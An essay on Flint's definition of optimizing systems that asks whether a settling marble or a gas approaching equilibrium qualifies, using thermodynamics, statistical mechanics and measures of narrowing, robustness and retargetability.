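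Flint doesn't hold this view. He dismissed the leaf because its supposed target set was enormous, which concerns the entropy of the end state, not the heat given off on the way. He replied to Chantiel that a container would be an optimizing system, much like a ball rolling down a hill, if it evaporated water poured anywhere into it and condensed it in one central spot.

The exclusion fails as a rule because it would apply far more clearly to Flint's builders than to the ball in the valley. An adult at rest gives off about 100 watts of heat, which at room temperature adds around 3.5 × 10²² bits of entropy to the surroundings every second. That is as much entropy as 20,000 marbles add by settling.

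Excluding only systems that produce too much entropy for what they achieve doesn't help either. Flint's square-root program takes about 1,300 steps to get from 1 to its answer. On a laptop, each step might take half a microsecond, and the processor core might draw 5 watts, so the whole run gives off around 3 millijoules of heat. The estimate x is usually a 64-bit number, so the program narrows it by 64 bits at most. That comes to about 5 × 10⁻⁵ joules per bit, against 4 × 10⁻⁵ for the marble. A faster program or a shallower bowl would change these figures, but no threshold based on them would reliably separate programs from marbles.

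One could instead look only at the entropy of whatever is supposed to be converging. This would exclude a gas spreading through a box, since the gas's own entropy rises. The marble would still count, because its position and velocity lose entropy.

### Excluding systems that only run down

A more promising reason to exclude the marble is that it merely uses up its stored energy on the way to equilibrium. Once it is at rest and at the same temperature as the bowl, it needs no energy to stay that way, whereas an animal has to keep eating to stay alive. Physicists call a system *far from equilibrium* when its state is very different from the one it would settle into if left alone. Many such systems last only while energy or matter flows through them.

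Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, makes this part of the definition of a goal. He reviews five signs by which people have tried to recognize goal-directed systems:

- reaching the same end from different beginnings
- plasticity
- persistence
- several actions working together
- negative feedback

All five, he argues, follow if a goal is a far-from-equilibrium attractor. This is close to Flint's definition with the condition about equilibrium added.

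Allen and Bickhard (2011), in *Normativity*, use the same physical condition for a different purpose. They are developmental and theoretical psychologists who want to explain how a mental representation can be right or wrong. They trace this possibility to systems far from equilibrium, where some things matter to whether the system continues, but they treat that as the start of a longer series of developments.

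Heylighen's condition could apply to the system while it is working or to the state it reaches, and the choice affects which cases the condition excludes. Three cases to consider are a wind-up robot that pushes a block to a mark on the floor, a whirlpool above a drain under a running tap, and a candle flame.

| System | Uses up a store of energy? | Far from equilibrium while active? | Needs energy to stay in its end state? |
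|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Yes, its height | Yes, while it rolls | No |
| Wind-up robot with a block | Yes, its spring | Yes | No |
| Mushroom in a sealed chamber | Yes, the nutrients | Yes | Yes |
| Whirlpool under a running tap | No | Yes | Yes |
| Candle flame | Yes, the wax | Yes | Yes |

A rule against using up stored energy would exclude the robot, the mushroom and the flame as well as the marble. It would also exclude Flint's builders in their sealed chamber, who live on the food they were locked in with. If someone replaced the robot's spring with a cable to the mains, the robot would count as optimizing, even though it would push the block in the same way.

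If a system only has to be far from equilibrium while it is working, the marble qualifies. At 5 cm above the bottom of the bowl, it has more than 10¹⁸ times the energy that jostling molecules would give it.

Heylighen's wording suggests that the attractor must be far from equilibrium, which excludes the marble. But once the robot has moved the block to the mark, the block stays there even after the spring has run down. A finished house stands without builders, and the square root of two stays stored on a disk with the power off. People often optimize something because they want a result that lasts by itself. Heylighen is defining goals and is mainly interested in the origin of life, so these cases may not trouble him, but they count against using his condition to repair a definition of optimization.

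A better version of the rule would depend on where the energy for a recovery comes from. Someone who lifts a settled marble up the side of the bowl supplies the energy that rolls it back. When someone slides the block along a level floor, the robot has to use energy from its own spring to bring the block back. The builders get their energy from food, the square-root program from the computer's power supply and the mushroom from nutrients in the soil. This physical difference separates the marble from the other examples, and it doesn't depend on whether the result needs energy to last.

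The whirlpool and the flame also recover with energy of their own. A whirlpool broken up with a spoon forms again, powered by the falling water. A flame bends in a draught and straightens afterwards, and it maintains its own fuel supply by melting the wax that the wick draws up. Few people would say that a whirlpool optimizes anything, so this version replaces one unwanted case with another.

It is also hard to measure how "far" a system is from equilibrium. Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss a standard measure, the relative entropy between the actual distribution of a system's states and its equilibrium distribution. Multiplied by k_B·T, it gives the most work anyone could extract as the system relaxes. But a system in contact with a hot and a cold body at once generally has no equilibrium distribution. Their example is the Bénard cell, a regular pattern of circulation in a layer of fluid with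 a hot surface below and a cool one above. It is plainly out of equilibrium, but we can't use this measure to calculate how far. Other measures use the strength of the flows through a system, but they have no clear connection with its ability to maintain itself.

### Why whirlpools might not count

Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, agree that being far from equilibrium isn't enough. They distinguish *terminal* processes, which run until some quantity reaches its highest or lowest possible value, from *target-directed* ones, which stop at a value that depends on something inside the system. A marble settling in a bowl is clearly a terminal process, like their examples of a thrown object falling to the ground, two magnets pulling together, sugar dissolving in tea and frozen food thawing.

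A target-directed process does work to change what would otherwise happen. Lifting an object off the floor opposes a terminal process, and putting on a coat slows one. Stirring tea also counts, even though it only makes the sugar dissolve faster. The same reasoning helps with Flint's robot that rolls a ball to the bottom of a valley. The ball might have got there anyway, but the robot makes a difference when something blocks the ball's path.

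Whirlpools and Bénard cells are also terminal on this account, for three reasons. They use up the energy difference that drives them, and do so faster as they become more regular. Their form comes from that energy difference and the material, so no separate self produces it. They also can't reproduce, since they spread only by disturbing the fluid next to them.

Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe a hypothetical molecular system, the *autogen*, to show how terminal processes could combine into a target-directed one. Two catalysts, A and B, each speed up the production of the other, and the reaction also releases a by-product. Without a container, the catalysts would use up their raw materials and drift apart. But the by-product molecules fit together into a closed shell, as the proteins around a virus do. Shells form most readily where the reaction is fastest, so they tend to trap catalysts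 inside, which stops the reaction and keeps A and B together. If the shell breaks where there are fresh raw materials, the reaction restarts and forms a new shell, or sometimes more than one.

Deacon and García-Valdecasas require at least two far-from-equilibrium processes that create the conditions for each other and keep each other from running to completion. The end state doesn't have to be far from equilibrium, because the autogen's target state is an inert capsule that needs no flow of energy while it stays closed. The requirement excludes the marble, the whirlpool and probably the candle flame, but includes the mushroom.

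Requiring an optimizer to maintain itself excludes too much, because neither the wind-up robot nor a computer running gradient descent produces or repairs itself. A defender could say that these machines get their targets from the people who built them, who do maintain themselves, but then the classification no longer depends on the physics of the robot. The distinction between internal and external conditions also depends on how the system is defined. The shape of the bowl is external to the marble but internal to the system of marble and bowl that Flint describes.

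Kolchinsky and Wolpert offer a test that someone could in principle carry out. They are interested in *autonomous agents*, far-from-equilibrium systems that actively maintain themselves, and they contrast these with Bénard cells, which appear whenever the surroundings have the right temperatures. An agent needs information about its environment. The test is to scramble that information and see whether the system still survives. They measure survival by the entropy S of the system's possible states after some chosen time, since a system that falls apart can be in many more states:

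value of information = S(after scrambling) − S(without scrambling)

They illustrate the test with three thought experiments:

- Swap rocks between fields. A year later they are no more likely to have crumbled, so the value is very low.
- Move hurricanes to other places with equally warm water below and cool air above. An hour later they are still going, so the value is again low, though a hurricane needs a constant flow of energy.
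- Take birds that have hidden food and put them in random environments. They can't find their food and are more likely to die within the year, so the value is high.

The value can even be negative, as it would be for a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it. The marble gets the same result as the rock. Swapping marbles between similar bowls doesn't change how they settle, so any information a marble carries about its bowl makes no difference. The whirlpool gets the same result as the hurricane.

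The test therefore separates the bird from the whirlpool, which Heylighen's condition alone doesn't do. But it also rejects the square-root program, because moving the laptop to another room with the same power supply changes neither the program's answer nor how long the laptop lasts. Kolchinsky and Wolpert designed the test to detect meaningful information and agency, so this isn't a fault in it. They also acknowledge that the scientist chooses how to measure survival, and that the results depend on the timescale and on the boundary between the system and its environment.

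### Requiring measurement or correlation

A food-hiding bird reduces uncertainty by using what it remembers, while a marble settling in a bowl does so by giving off heat. A stricter definition of optimization could therefore include only systems that lower entropy by using information.

Daniel C draws the distinctions such a rule would need. He imagines an agent that narrows the possible states of another part of the world, called the subsystem, and gives three possibilities for where the lost entropy can go.

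The agent can release waste heat into the environment, which raises the environment's entropy by at least as much as the subsystem's entropy falls.

**Memory.** The agent can measure the subsystem and store the result. Daniel C's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that controls a small door between two halves of a box of gas. The demon opens the door for molecules approaching from the left and closes it for those from the right, until all the gas is on the right. A molecule on the right may have started on either side. Because the laws of motion are reversible, the final state must still differ depending on where the molecule started, and the demon's memory holds that difference. The memory gains at least as much entropy as the gas loses.

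**Mutual information.** An agent that already has information about the subsystem can use it without producing any new entropy. Suppose a switch is up or down with equal probability, and a note correctly records which. The switch and the note each have one bit of entropy, but the pair also has only one bit, because each determines the other:

1 + 1 − 1 = 1

The subtracted bit is their mutual information. Someone then flips the switch only if the note reads "up". The switch always ends down, so its entropy is zero. The note still has one bit, so the total is still one bit. In the ideal case, nothing has become warmer.

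The note is then out of date. Reusing the paper requires erasing it, which releases heat. A demon with a limited memory also has to erase it once it is full. Storing entropy in memory can therefore postpone the heat, but a machine that has to keep running can't avoid it indefinitely.

Daniel C counts memory, mutual information and waste heat all as ways of optimizing, and he proposes no exclusion. One could construct a stricter rule from his categories that accepts memory and mutual information but not waste heat. That rule would exclude the marble, whose lost entropy goes into the glass and the air.

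Daniel C defines shared information using Kolmogorov complexity, as the amount by which knowing one state shortens the shortest program for the other. Whether two states share information is then a fact about the states, whereas it otherwise seems to depend on someone's probabilities. This gives the rule one advantage over accounts based on what an observer expects, though the exact amount of shared information still depends slightly on the choice of programming language.

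The boundary between heat and memory is harder to draw. As the marble settles, the molecules around it take on a pattern that depends on where it started, so the glass briefly contains a rough record of its path. Daniel C says that an agent could compress any regularity in its waste heat before releasing it, and that mixing with the environment then destroys the regularity. If we lined the bowl with soft clay, the marble would leave a groove that lasted for years, but it would be absurd to call the marble an optimizer in a clay bowl and not in a glass one.

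A defender can avoid this by requiring the record to affect what happens next. The demon's measurement determines whether the door opens, but the groove is only a trace of where the marble has been. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe the demon's arrangement as *feedback control*, in which one part of a system acquires information about another and uses it to keep one of them out of equilibrium.

The strict rule also excludes the gradient descent program that Flint uses to introduce his definition, for the same reason it excludes the marble. Close to the answer, each step of the program multiplies the remaining error by about 0.984, so different starting numbers move closer together until the computer stores the same digits for all of them. The program also overwrites each earlier value of x. No one can tell from the final number whether the estimate started at 1 or someone changed it to 5 along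 the way, so this information must have left the memory as heat.

The program could easily comply by saving each old value of x in a list, which would take about 10 kilobytes for the whole run. On hardware that computes reversibly, the list would absorb the lost entropy, so the calculation wouldn't have to give off any heat. The estimate would still follow the same path and recover from the same disturbances. It is hard to believe that the list determines whether the program is optimizing, especially as someone could delete it a minute later.

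The program also follows nearly the same equation as the ball. If friction is so strong that the ball's mass hardly matters, the equation reduces to c·x′ = −k·x, and the ball moves at a speed proportional to the slope beneath it. Gradient descent does this in small steps. A bead in thick oil, on a wire shaped like (x² − 2)², would also settle at the square root of two if it started at 1. Programmers often add a term called momentum to gradient descent, which makes it a stepwise version of the ball's full equation. With momentum but no equivalent of friction, the estimate would swing back and forth and never settle.

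*Bridging the Gap* (2025) combines an energy condition with an information condition. On its account, goals arise gradually, when a far-from-equilibrium system acquires reliable information about its environment and uses it to control what keeps the system going. This would exclude the marble, which has no such information, and the whirlpool, which doesn't use any. It would also exclude the square-root program, which does nothing to keep its computer running. The account may well be right about how living things came to have goals, but its conditions seem stricter than optimization requires.

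At each step of the program, the processor copies x from memory, works out the slope from the copy, and uses the result to change the original. On a more generous reading of the information rule, making the copy is a measurement, and changing x uses the correlation between the copy and the original. The processor releases heat when it discards the copy. The marble has no such copy of its position. The bowl pushes on it directly, with a force that depends on where the marble is.

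If we require a separate record that controls the correction, gradient descent and a thermostat pass, but the marble and the whirlpool fail. The thermostat passes because a metal strip bends with the temperature of the room, and the bend switches the heater on or off. This is the most successful of these exclusions, but it no longer has much to do with dissipation, because a thermostat passes regardless of how much heat it wastes.

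## Whether a gas reaching equilibrium converges on a small set

A marble comes to rest because its position and velocity lose entropy to the glass and the air. A gas in a sealed, insulated box can't lose entropy to its surroundings, and its entropy rises as it spreads. It still ends up evenly spread from almost any starting condition. Whether the evenly spread states form a small target set depends on what counts as a state.

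### One hundred molecules in two halves

Suppose a box holds 100 molecules, and we record only which half each molecule is in. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A full microstate also includes every molecule's exact position and velocity, but if the molecules hardly interact, each arrangement covers the same volume of phase space. The share of arrangements with a given property therefore equals the share of microstates with it.

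Only one arrangement has all 100 molecules on the left, while about 10²⁹ have exactly 50 there. Arrangements with 40 to 60 on the left make up 96.5% of the total. If we treat that range as the target set and apply Yudkowsky's measure, which turns the fraction of states inside the target into bits, the gas scores very little for reaching it:

−log₂(0.965) ≈ 0.05 bits

An observer who can't tell the molecules apart might count only the possible totals on the left, from 0 to 100. Of these 101 totals, 21 lie between 40 and 60, which gives a much higher score:

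−log₂(21/101) ≈ 2.3 bits

The gas behaves the same way in both calculations. The second gives equal weight to a total of 0, which one arrangement produces, and a total of 50, which 10²⁹ arrangements produce. A device that collects every molecule on the left scores 100 bits if we count arrangements but 6.7 bits if we count totals.

The disagreement grows with the number of molecules, N. *Essentially Ergodic Behaviour* (2020) points out that deviations of up to about √N molecules are too small to notice in a large gas, yet cover the vast majority of configurations. For 100 molecules, √N is 10, which gives the range from 40 to 60. The same rule gives these scores for larger gases:

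| Molecules | Largest deviation from an even split | Microstates in the range | Score by microstates | Score by totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 96.5% | 0.05 bits | 2.3 bits |
| 10,000 | 100 | 95.6% | 0.07 bits | 5.6 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 95.5% | 0.07 bits | 9.0 bits |
| 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 95.4% | 0.07 bits | 32 bits |

If the range instead stays at 40% to 60% of the molecules as their number grows, the score by totals stays at 2.3 bits, but the score by microstates falls towards zero. With 1,000 molecules, only about two microstates in ten billion lie outside the range. For a gas of 10²⁰ molecules, Goldstein estimates in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* that the non-equilibrium microstates together take up about one part in 10 to the power 10²⁰.

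### Flint on the universe and the hot rock

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint counts microstates to decide whether the whole universe, treated as a closed system heading for equilibrium, is an optimizing system. The basin is every configuration of matter and energy, and the target set is the configurations of maximum entropy. A configuration picked at random would almost certainly be a nearly uniform gas, so the target set contains almost the entire basin. The only states outside it are extremely unusual ones with stars and galaxies in them. He concludes that the universe doesn't qualify, or is at most an "extremely weak optimizing system".

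This argument is stronger for a box of gas than for the universe. Gravity pulls matter into clumps, so a uniform gas may not be the state of highest entropy on very large scales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the philosopher John Earman's objection that Boltzmann entropy is not well defined for the universes described by general relativity, so it can't be said to have started out low.

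Flint gave the same answer when Chantiel asked whether a hot rock optimizes for the temperature of the air around it. He said we have to look at the rock and the air together. If every particle in both got a random share of the heat, the rock's average would almost certainly be very close to the air's, because both contain so many particles. Most configurations of the whole system therefore already have equal temperatures.

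That is true of the rock and the air, but Flint's ball also fails to qualify if we consider the whole system. As another commenter pointed out, a fixed amount of energy can keep a ball moving in only a few ways but can spread among the molecules of the ball and the table in vastly more. A settling marble gives off heat, so the marble, bowl and air together have about 2 to the power 1.7 × 10¹⁸ times as many microstates with the marble at the bottom as with it 5 cm up. Counted this way, the marble's target set is also almost the whole state space.

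If we leave out the air, however, the rock converges. A 1-kilogram rock that cools from 350 to 300 kelvin loses about 120 joules per kelvin of entropy, or 1.3 × 10²⁵ bits, while the air gains slightly more. Flint can't consistently consider the ball on its own but the rock only together with its surroundings. If both are described the same way, either both converge or neither does.

A gas in an insulated box has no surroundings to leave out of the description, so it can appear to converge only if the description omits details of the gas itself, such as where each molecule is.

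### Whether anything pushes the gas

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that nothing pushes the universe towards equilibrium. In his view, it wanders among its possible states, and we should usually expect to find it in equilibrium because most of those states are equilibrium states. Goldstein's account of Boltzmann supports him. The laws of motion do not favour an equilibrium microstate over any other, even one with all the gas at one end, and equilibrium microstates are special only because there are so many of them.

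A model that Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest proposed in 1907 shows how wandering can look like a push. At each step, we pick one of the 100 molecules at random and move it to the other half of the box. If 80 are on the left, there is an 80% chance that the next move takes one away from the left and a 20% chance that it adds one. The expected total falls from 80 to 79.4. For any number L on the left:

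expected change in L = −(L − 50)/50

The total drifts back towards 50 at a speed proportional to its distance from 50, like a bead sliding through thick oil to the bottom of a bowl. On average, the imbalance halves after about 34 moves. No molecule is drawn to either side, so Wentworth is right about the molecules. But someone who could see only the total would find that it returns to 50 after every disturbance, and could reasonably call this a tendency.

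The total can also move far from 50. In the Ehrenfests' model, the average time between visits to the state with every molecule on the left is 2¹⁰⁰ moves. If each molecule changes sides a thousand times a second, that is about 4 × 10¹⁷ years, roughly 30 million times the age of the universe. Ernst Zermelo had cited such returns as an objection to the theory of gases. In a reply quoted by Goldstein, Boltzmann compared him to a dice player who works out that a run of 1,000 ones is possible and concludes that the dice must be loaded because he has never seen such a run.

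Wentworth's explanation also needs to assume that the gas wanders. The philosophers of physics Jos Uffink and Roman Frigg argue that the size of the equilibrium region can't by itself explain why a gas gets there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if nothing in the box ever moved, the count of arrangements would pick out the same equilibrium region, but the gas would never reach it. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) adds that a system whose motion is too regular might avoid equilibrium. If molecules all start on the left and bounce straight up and down without ever colliding, they stay on the left forever. Goldstein replies that the laws of motion or the starting state would have to be ridiculously special for a gas to stay out of equilibrium.

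Thermodynamics doesn't explain the approach to equilibrium either. *Reconceptualising equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics and characterising its existence* (2015) credits Brown and Uffink with pointing out that the theory has to assume it in a separate postulate, which they call the "Minus First Law". So the tendency to reach equilibrium, which is part of Flint's definition, depends on how a system moves and is a separate question from the size of the target set.

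### A metal bar and two ways of counting

Another commenter on Flint's essay asked whether a metal bar is an optimizer. Its target set is the states of uniform temperature, and its basin is every temperature distribution that doesn't vaporize it. The bar is sturdier than an AI system in one respect, since it still conducts heat after losing a tiny piece, while removing a tiny piece of a computer might disable the AI completely.

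This commenter also thought Flint was wrong to say that the universe's target set is *almost* as big as its basin:

- If we count macrostates, equilibrium is perhaps a single one of them, which makes the universe an extremely powerful optimizer, though a very slow one.
- If we count microstates, the target set is exactly the same as the basin. A low-entropy microstate is no less likely than any other single microstate, so there is no reason to leave it out of the target. A system will stumble out of any small, unremarkable set of states in the same way.

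The commenter preferred to count macrostates, because they are what people care about and how people naturally divide up the world.

The 100-molecule example illustrates the point about microstates. If a collection of insulated boxes starts with every microstate equally represented, 96.5% of the boxes have 40 to 60 molecules on the left. Because the motion preserves phase-space volume (Liouville's theorem), 96.5% are still in that range an hour later. Most of the boxes that started outside the range have moved in, but exactly as many others have moved out, so by this count the gas isn't even a weak optimizer.

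Physics also gives some support to the case for macrostates. The temperatures along a bar obey the heat equation, under which heat flows from hotter parts to colder ones at a rate proportional to the temperature difference. In an insulated iron bar 20 cm long, the difference between the two ends halves about every two minutes. The present temperatures are enough to predict later ones, so they meet the criterion physicists use to choose variables for an attractor. Any two temperature patterns with the same total heat approach the same uniform pattern, and we can see that they converge without needing a way of counting.

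The temperature pattern is still a different kind of description from a marble's position and velocity. A marble's position is also an average over its atoms, but its position and momentum together are mechanical coordinates with their own phase-space volume, which friction shrinks. A temperature pattern summarizes atoms whose microscopic motions are becoming more disordered, so an insulated bar's entropy rises as its temperature evens out.

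The commenter Alenglander passed on a view opposed to Flint's, that a system which brings nearly everything into its target set is a strong optimizer, not a weak one. This view is natural for the states people set up in laboratories, since a gas that starts with all 100 molecules on the left will almost certainly be split fairly evenly later. But the collection of boxes shows that a gas that could start in any arrangement is no more likely to be in the range later than at the start. If the basin includes only the one arrangement with every molecule on the left, the target set is about 10³⁰ times as large as the basin, while Flint's definition requires it to be smaller. The opposing view judges a system by how reliably it reaches its target, which is only part of Flint's definition.

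### A ranking by entropy

Replacing the target set with a ranking by entropy may not avoid the question of size. A gas does move up such a ranking as it spreads, but Flint remarked that the ranking would be almost flat, because nearly every state has nearly the highest possible entropy.

In the 100-molecule example, we can measure the entropy of a total as the base-2 logarithm of the number of arrangements that produce it. The entropy is 0 bits for a total of 0, 93.5 bits for a total of 40, and 96.3 bits for a total of 50. Totals within 3 bits of the maximum account for 96.5% of all arrangements. With 10²⁰ molecules, about 95% of arrangements are still within 3 bits of the maximum, but entropy ranges from 0 to about 10²⁰ bits.

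A ranking of marble states by energy is much less flat. In a smooth bowl, the phase-space volume of states below a given energy grows with the square of that energy, so a quarter of the marble's possible states have less than half the maximum energy, and only 1% have less than a tenth of it. A marble losing energy therefore moves into ever smaller sets of states, while a gas gaining entropy moves into larger ones.

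The flatness still depends on counting microstates. Only 21 of the 101 totals lie in the top 3 bits, so counting totals instead gives the ranking a clear slope.

Ranking the complete states of a closed system poses a further difficulty. *Demystifying the Second Law of Thermodynamics* considers a system with finitely many states and a reversible rule, under which every state has exactly one predecessor. If a quantity never decreases from one step to the next in such a system, it can never increase either. Advancing every state by one step only shuffles the states, so the quantity's total over all of them stays the same. A rise anywhere would therefore require a fall somewhere else, which the assumption rules out.

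Such a system therefore cannot keep moving up any ranking of its microstates. Entropy is consistent with the proof because the entropy of a macrostate usually rises but occasionally falls. Dovetail's ordering-based definition must either allow occasional moves down the ordering or apply only to systems that can lose entropy to their surroundings.

### Whether physics supplies a correct count

Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that dummy variables, which can make a basin as large as we like, also inflate any score. If we attach ten switches to the box of gas and a mechanism that turns them all off, the number of possible arrangements rises from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹¹⁰ and the score rises from 0.05 to 10.05 bits. Gleave wanted an invariance theorem, a proof that different ways of describing a system give nearly the same answer.

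Phase-space volume seems the natural measure, because the laws of motion preserve it. It also accounts for the switches if we describe the whole closed system. A mechanism that turns off ten switches in unknown positions has to pass at least ten bits of entropy to something else, so there is no net gain. If we leave out the waste heat, we still count a gain of ten bits. That gain measures something real, since the mechanism does set the switches, but it has nothing to do with the gas.

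Preserving volume doesn't single out one measure, because the motion also preserves volume when states are weighted by their energy. Physicists usually fix the energy first, and *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (2013) asks what justifies the standard measure even then. Volume also doesn't determine which microstates to group together. *The Ergodic Hypothesis* (2023) notes that Boltzmann's definition of equilibrium depends on a particular physical division of phase space into macrostates.

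Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, offer a measure that doesn't need variables such as temperature or density. They divide phase space into small cells and define the entropy of a cell x as:

S(x) = K(x) + log π(x)

Here K(x) is the cell's Kolmogorov complexity, and π(x) is its phase-space volume. A gas with all its molecules in one place has low entropy, because its coordinates repeat and a short program can describe it. A typical evenly spread gas has no short description, so a gas that spreads through an insulated box gains entropy on this measure too.

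K(x) depends on which computer runs the program, but switching computers changes it by at most the length of an interpreter that lets one run the other's programs. Ebtekar and Hutter give a pessimistic example of a 12-gibibyte interpreter, which they say is far larger than any practical one they know of. Even then, the two computers would agree on the entropy of every system to within 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin.

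This comes close to the theorem that Gleave wanted, at least for large systems. Twelve gibibytes is about 10¹¹ bits, or 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin of entropy. That is negligible for a gas of 10²⁰ molecules, which gains 10²⁰ bits when it doubles its volume. But it is far more than the 120 or so bits that the marble's position and velocity lose, or the 64 bits at most by which Flint's square-root program narrows its estimate. Even a one-kilobyte interpreter would be about 8,000 bits long. The theorem can therefore settle which way a large gas moves, but not a close comparison between a marble and a small program.

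The measure also depends on the choice of cells. Ebtekar and Hutter need cells for which the present cell alone determines the probabilities of all future ones. They say it is still an open problem which divisions of phase space come close to this. One standard division uses Planck's constant to set the cell size.

The count can be objective even without a single correct division. *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?* (Robertson and Prunkl, 2023) discusses two gases separated by a partition. Alice has membranes that let one gas through but not the other, while Bob can't tell the gases apart. When someone removes the partition, Alice loses a chance to extract work, and for her the entropy rises by nR ln 2, where n is the amount of gas in moles and R is the gas constant. That is one bit per molecule if the two sides hold equal amounts. For Bob, the entropy stays the same. Robertson and Prunkl conclude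 that entropy is relative to the operations available, much as the time between two events is relative to a frame of reference in special relativity. Everyone who knows which operations a person can perform can agree on the entropy relative to those operations.

Their argument makes it reasonable to use more than one count, but it doesn't support counting all 101 totals equally. Alice and Bob group microstates differently, but the weight each gives a group depends on its volume, so neither would treat a macrostate with one arrangement as equal to one with 10²⁹. Someone who cares only about the density of a gas can reasonably say that its density converges, but the physical counts don't support the claim that the gas itself moves into a small part of its state space.

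### A gas in contact with a heat bath

Most real gases aren't insulated. If the walls of the box stay at a fixed temperature T and can absorb or supply any amount of heat, physicists call them a *heat bath*. The total entropy of the gas and the bath still rises, but the entropy of the gas alone can fall. *Fundamentals of statistical mechanics*, a set of lecture notes, explains that the quantity to follow is then the gas's *free energy*:

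F = E − TS

Here E is the energy of the gas and S its entropy. When the energy of the gas changes by ΔE, the bath loses that amount of heat and its entropy changes by −ΔE/T. The total change is therefore:

ΔS − ΔE/T = −ΔF/T

On average, total entropy can't fall, so the free energy F can't rise, and the gas settles where F is lowest. Like the marble's energy, F decreases until the system reaches its resting state.

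A low free energy doesn't always mean a small target set. When 100 molecules that hardly interact spread from half of a box to the whole box at a constant temperature, their energy stays the same. Their free energy falls only because their entropy rises by 100 bits, so the gas ends up in a larger set of states than it started in.

For the gas to converge on the target, the target must also have lower energy. Suppose a force lowers a molecule's energy by 5k_B·T whenever it is in the left half. At equilibrium, each molecule is about 148 times as likely to be on the left as on the right, and at least 97 of the 100 molecules are on the left about 99.5% of the time. Only about 167,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements have that many molecules on the left, so reaching one of them scores about 83 bits, compared with 0.05 for the even split. If someone pushes the molecules to the right, they return to the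 left, releasing heat to the walls.

If the box is insulated, so that its walls absorb no heat, the gas as a whole does not converge. Suppose half the molecules start on each side, at the temperature T. Molecules that move to the left speed up, and the energy they gain stays in the gas. If each molecule is a single atom, the temperature rises to about 2.3 times its original value, and about 10 molecules remain on the right. The entropy of the molecules' positions falls by about 50 bits, but the entropy of their velocities rises by about 180 bits. The molecules gather on the left only because their motion becomes more disordered. With a heat bath, the walls take up that disorder, and the gas as a whole converges.

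The marble is an extreme case of the same process. At 5 cm above the bottom of the bowl, its extra energy is about 10¹⁸ times k_B·T, compared with 5 times k_B·T for the molecules. In the formula for F, this energy far outweighs the entropy the marble loses, so minimizing free energy takes the marble almost exactly to the lowest point.

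## Treating optimization as a matter of degree

Physics gives us a reason not to count a gas in an insulated box as optimizing, but no reason to exclude a marble settling in a bowl, because the marble converges when we describe it separately from the glass and the air. Someone who still thinks the marble is a poor example can say that it optimizes, but very weakly. That would explain why people hesitate to call it an optimizer, just as they hesitate to call a lukewarm bath hot.

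### From a ball to a ball with a robot

*The ground of optimization* compares two valleys. In one, a ball rolls to the lowest point on its own. The other also contains an intelligent robot whose goal is to get the ball there. A barrier across the slope stops the ball in the first valley, but the robot in the second lifts the ball over it. Flint expects a well-designed robot to overcome many obstacles that gravity can't, so he counts the valley with the robot as a stronger case of optimization.

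He says that a sequence of systems connects the two valleys, and that the difference between optimizing and not optimizing is therefore "a continuous gradient of increasing robustness to perturbations". He doesn't list the systems in between, but we can imagine a series in which it is hard to say where optimization begins. A motor that shakes the valley would free a ball from small dents. A spring-loaded paddle could knock it over a low wall. A wheeled machine that pushes the ball downhill, and backs away when it meets resistance, would get it round some larger obstacles, and a robot that can plan a route would get it round most of them.

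The robot also makes the system vulnerable in new ways. Flint points out that cutting a wire or flipping a bit in its memory can disable it, while hardly any microscopic change will stop a ball from rolling downhill. Other small changes leave the robot working but give it a different goal. Reversing a sign in its code, for example, may make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest.

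Disabling the robot does less harm than Flint suggests. If the robot stops working in an open valley, the ball still rolls down. It fails to arrive only if a barrier or the broken robot blocks its way. Reversing the robot's goal does more harm, because the robot then keeps the ball from a place it would have reached unaided.

### Narrowing, robustness and retargetability

Calling the ball a weak optimizer could mean three different things, because there are at least three scales on which to place it.

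*Narrowing* is how much smaller the target set is than the basin of attraction:

narrowing in bits = log₂(size of basin / size of target set)

Daniel C illustrates optimization with a skilled chess player, who can start from many different mid-game positions and steer most of them towards the few in which the opponent's king is trapped.

*Robustness* is the range of disturbances that a system recovers from. Flint measures it by the number of dimensions along which we can disturb the system and how large a disturbance it can recover from along each. A self-driving car can still reach its destination if someone moves it to another street, but not if someone overwrites critical parts of its code.

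*Retargetability* measures how small a change to a system would make it converge just as robustly on a different target set. Flint asks whether a microscopic change is enough. It is for a robot that carries a vase to a chosen spot, because the spot is stored in a few memory cells. It is also enough for his square-root program. Changing one binary digit turns the 2 in its slope formula into a 3, and the program then finds the square root of three.

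Narrowing and robustness overlap, because a system can recover from a disturbance only if the disturbance leaves it inside its basin. Flint gives both valleys the same basin, which is everywhere the ball might start. But if the robot can deal with barriers, its basin also includes valleys with barriers in them.

The two scales still measure different things, because narrowing depends on the volume of the basin and robustness depends on how far the settled state is from the basin's edges. A bowl 20 cm across covers about 314 square centimetres, and so does a gutter 2 cm wide and 157 cm long that slopes down to a point in the middle, so a marble can start from the same area in each. But a sideways push of just over 1 cm knocks a settled marble out of the gutter, while a settled marble in the bowl has 10 cm of room in every direction.

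The table applies the scales to four systems. The ball's figures are those worked out earlier for a marble in a bowl, the metal bar is 1 kilogram of iron cooling from 350 to 300 kelvin in a large room, and the tree contains a tonne of dry wood.

| System | Narrowing | Disturbances it recovers from | Smallest change that gives a new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | About 120 bits | Changes in position and speed | Reshaping or tilting the valley |
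| Ball with robot | About 120 bits, counting only the ball | Changes in position and speed, and many barriers | A few bits in the robot's memory |
| Cooling metal bar | About 7 × 10²⁴ bits | Any heating that doesn't vaporize it, and the loss of a piece | Warming or cooling the whole room |
| Tree | About 3 × 10²⁹ bits | Loss of leaves and branches, sometimes of the whole trunk | New DNA in every cell, or in one cell at the very start |

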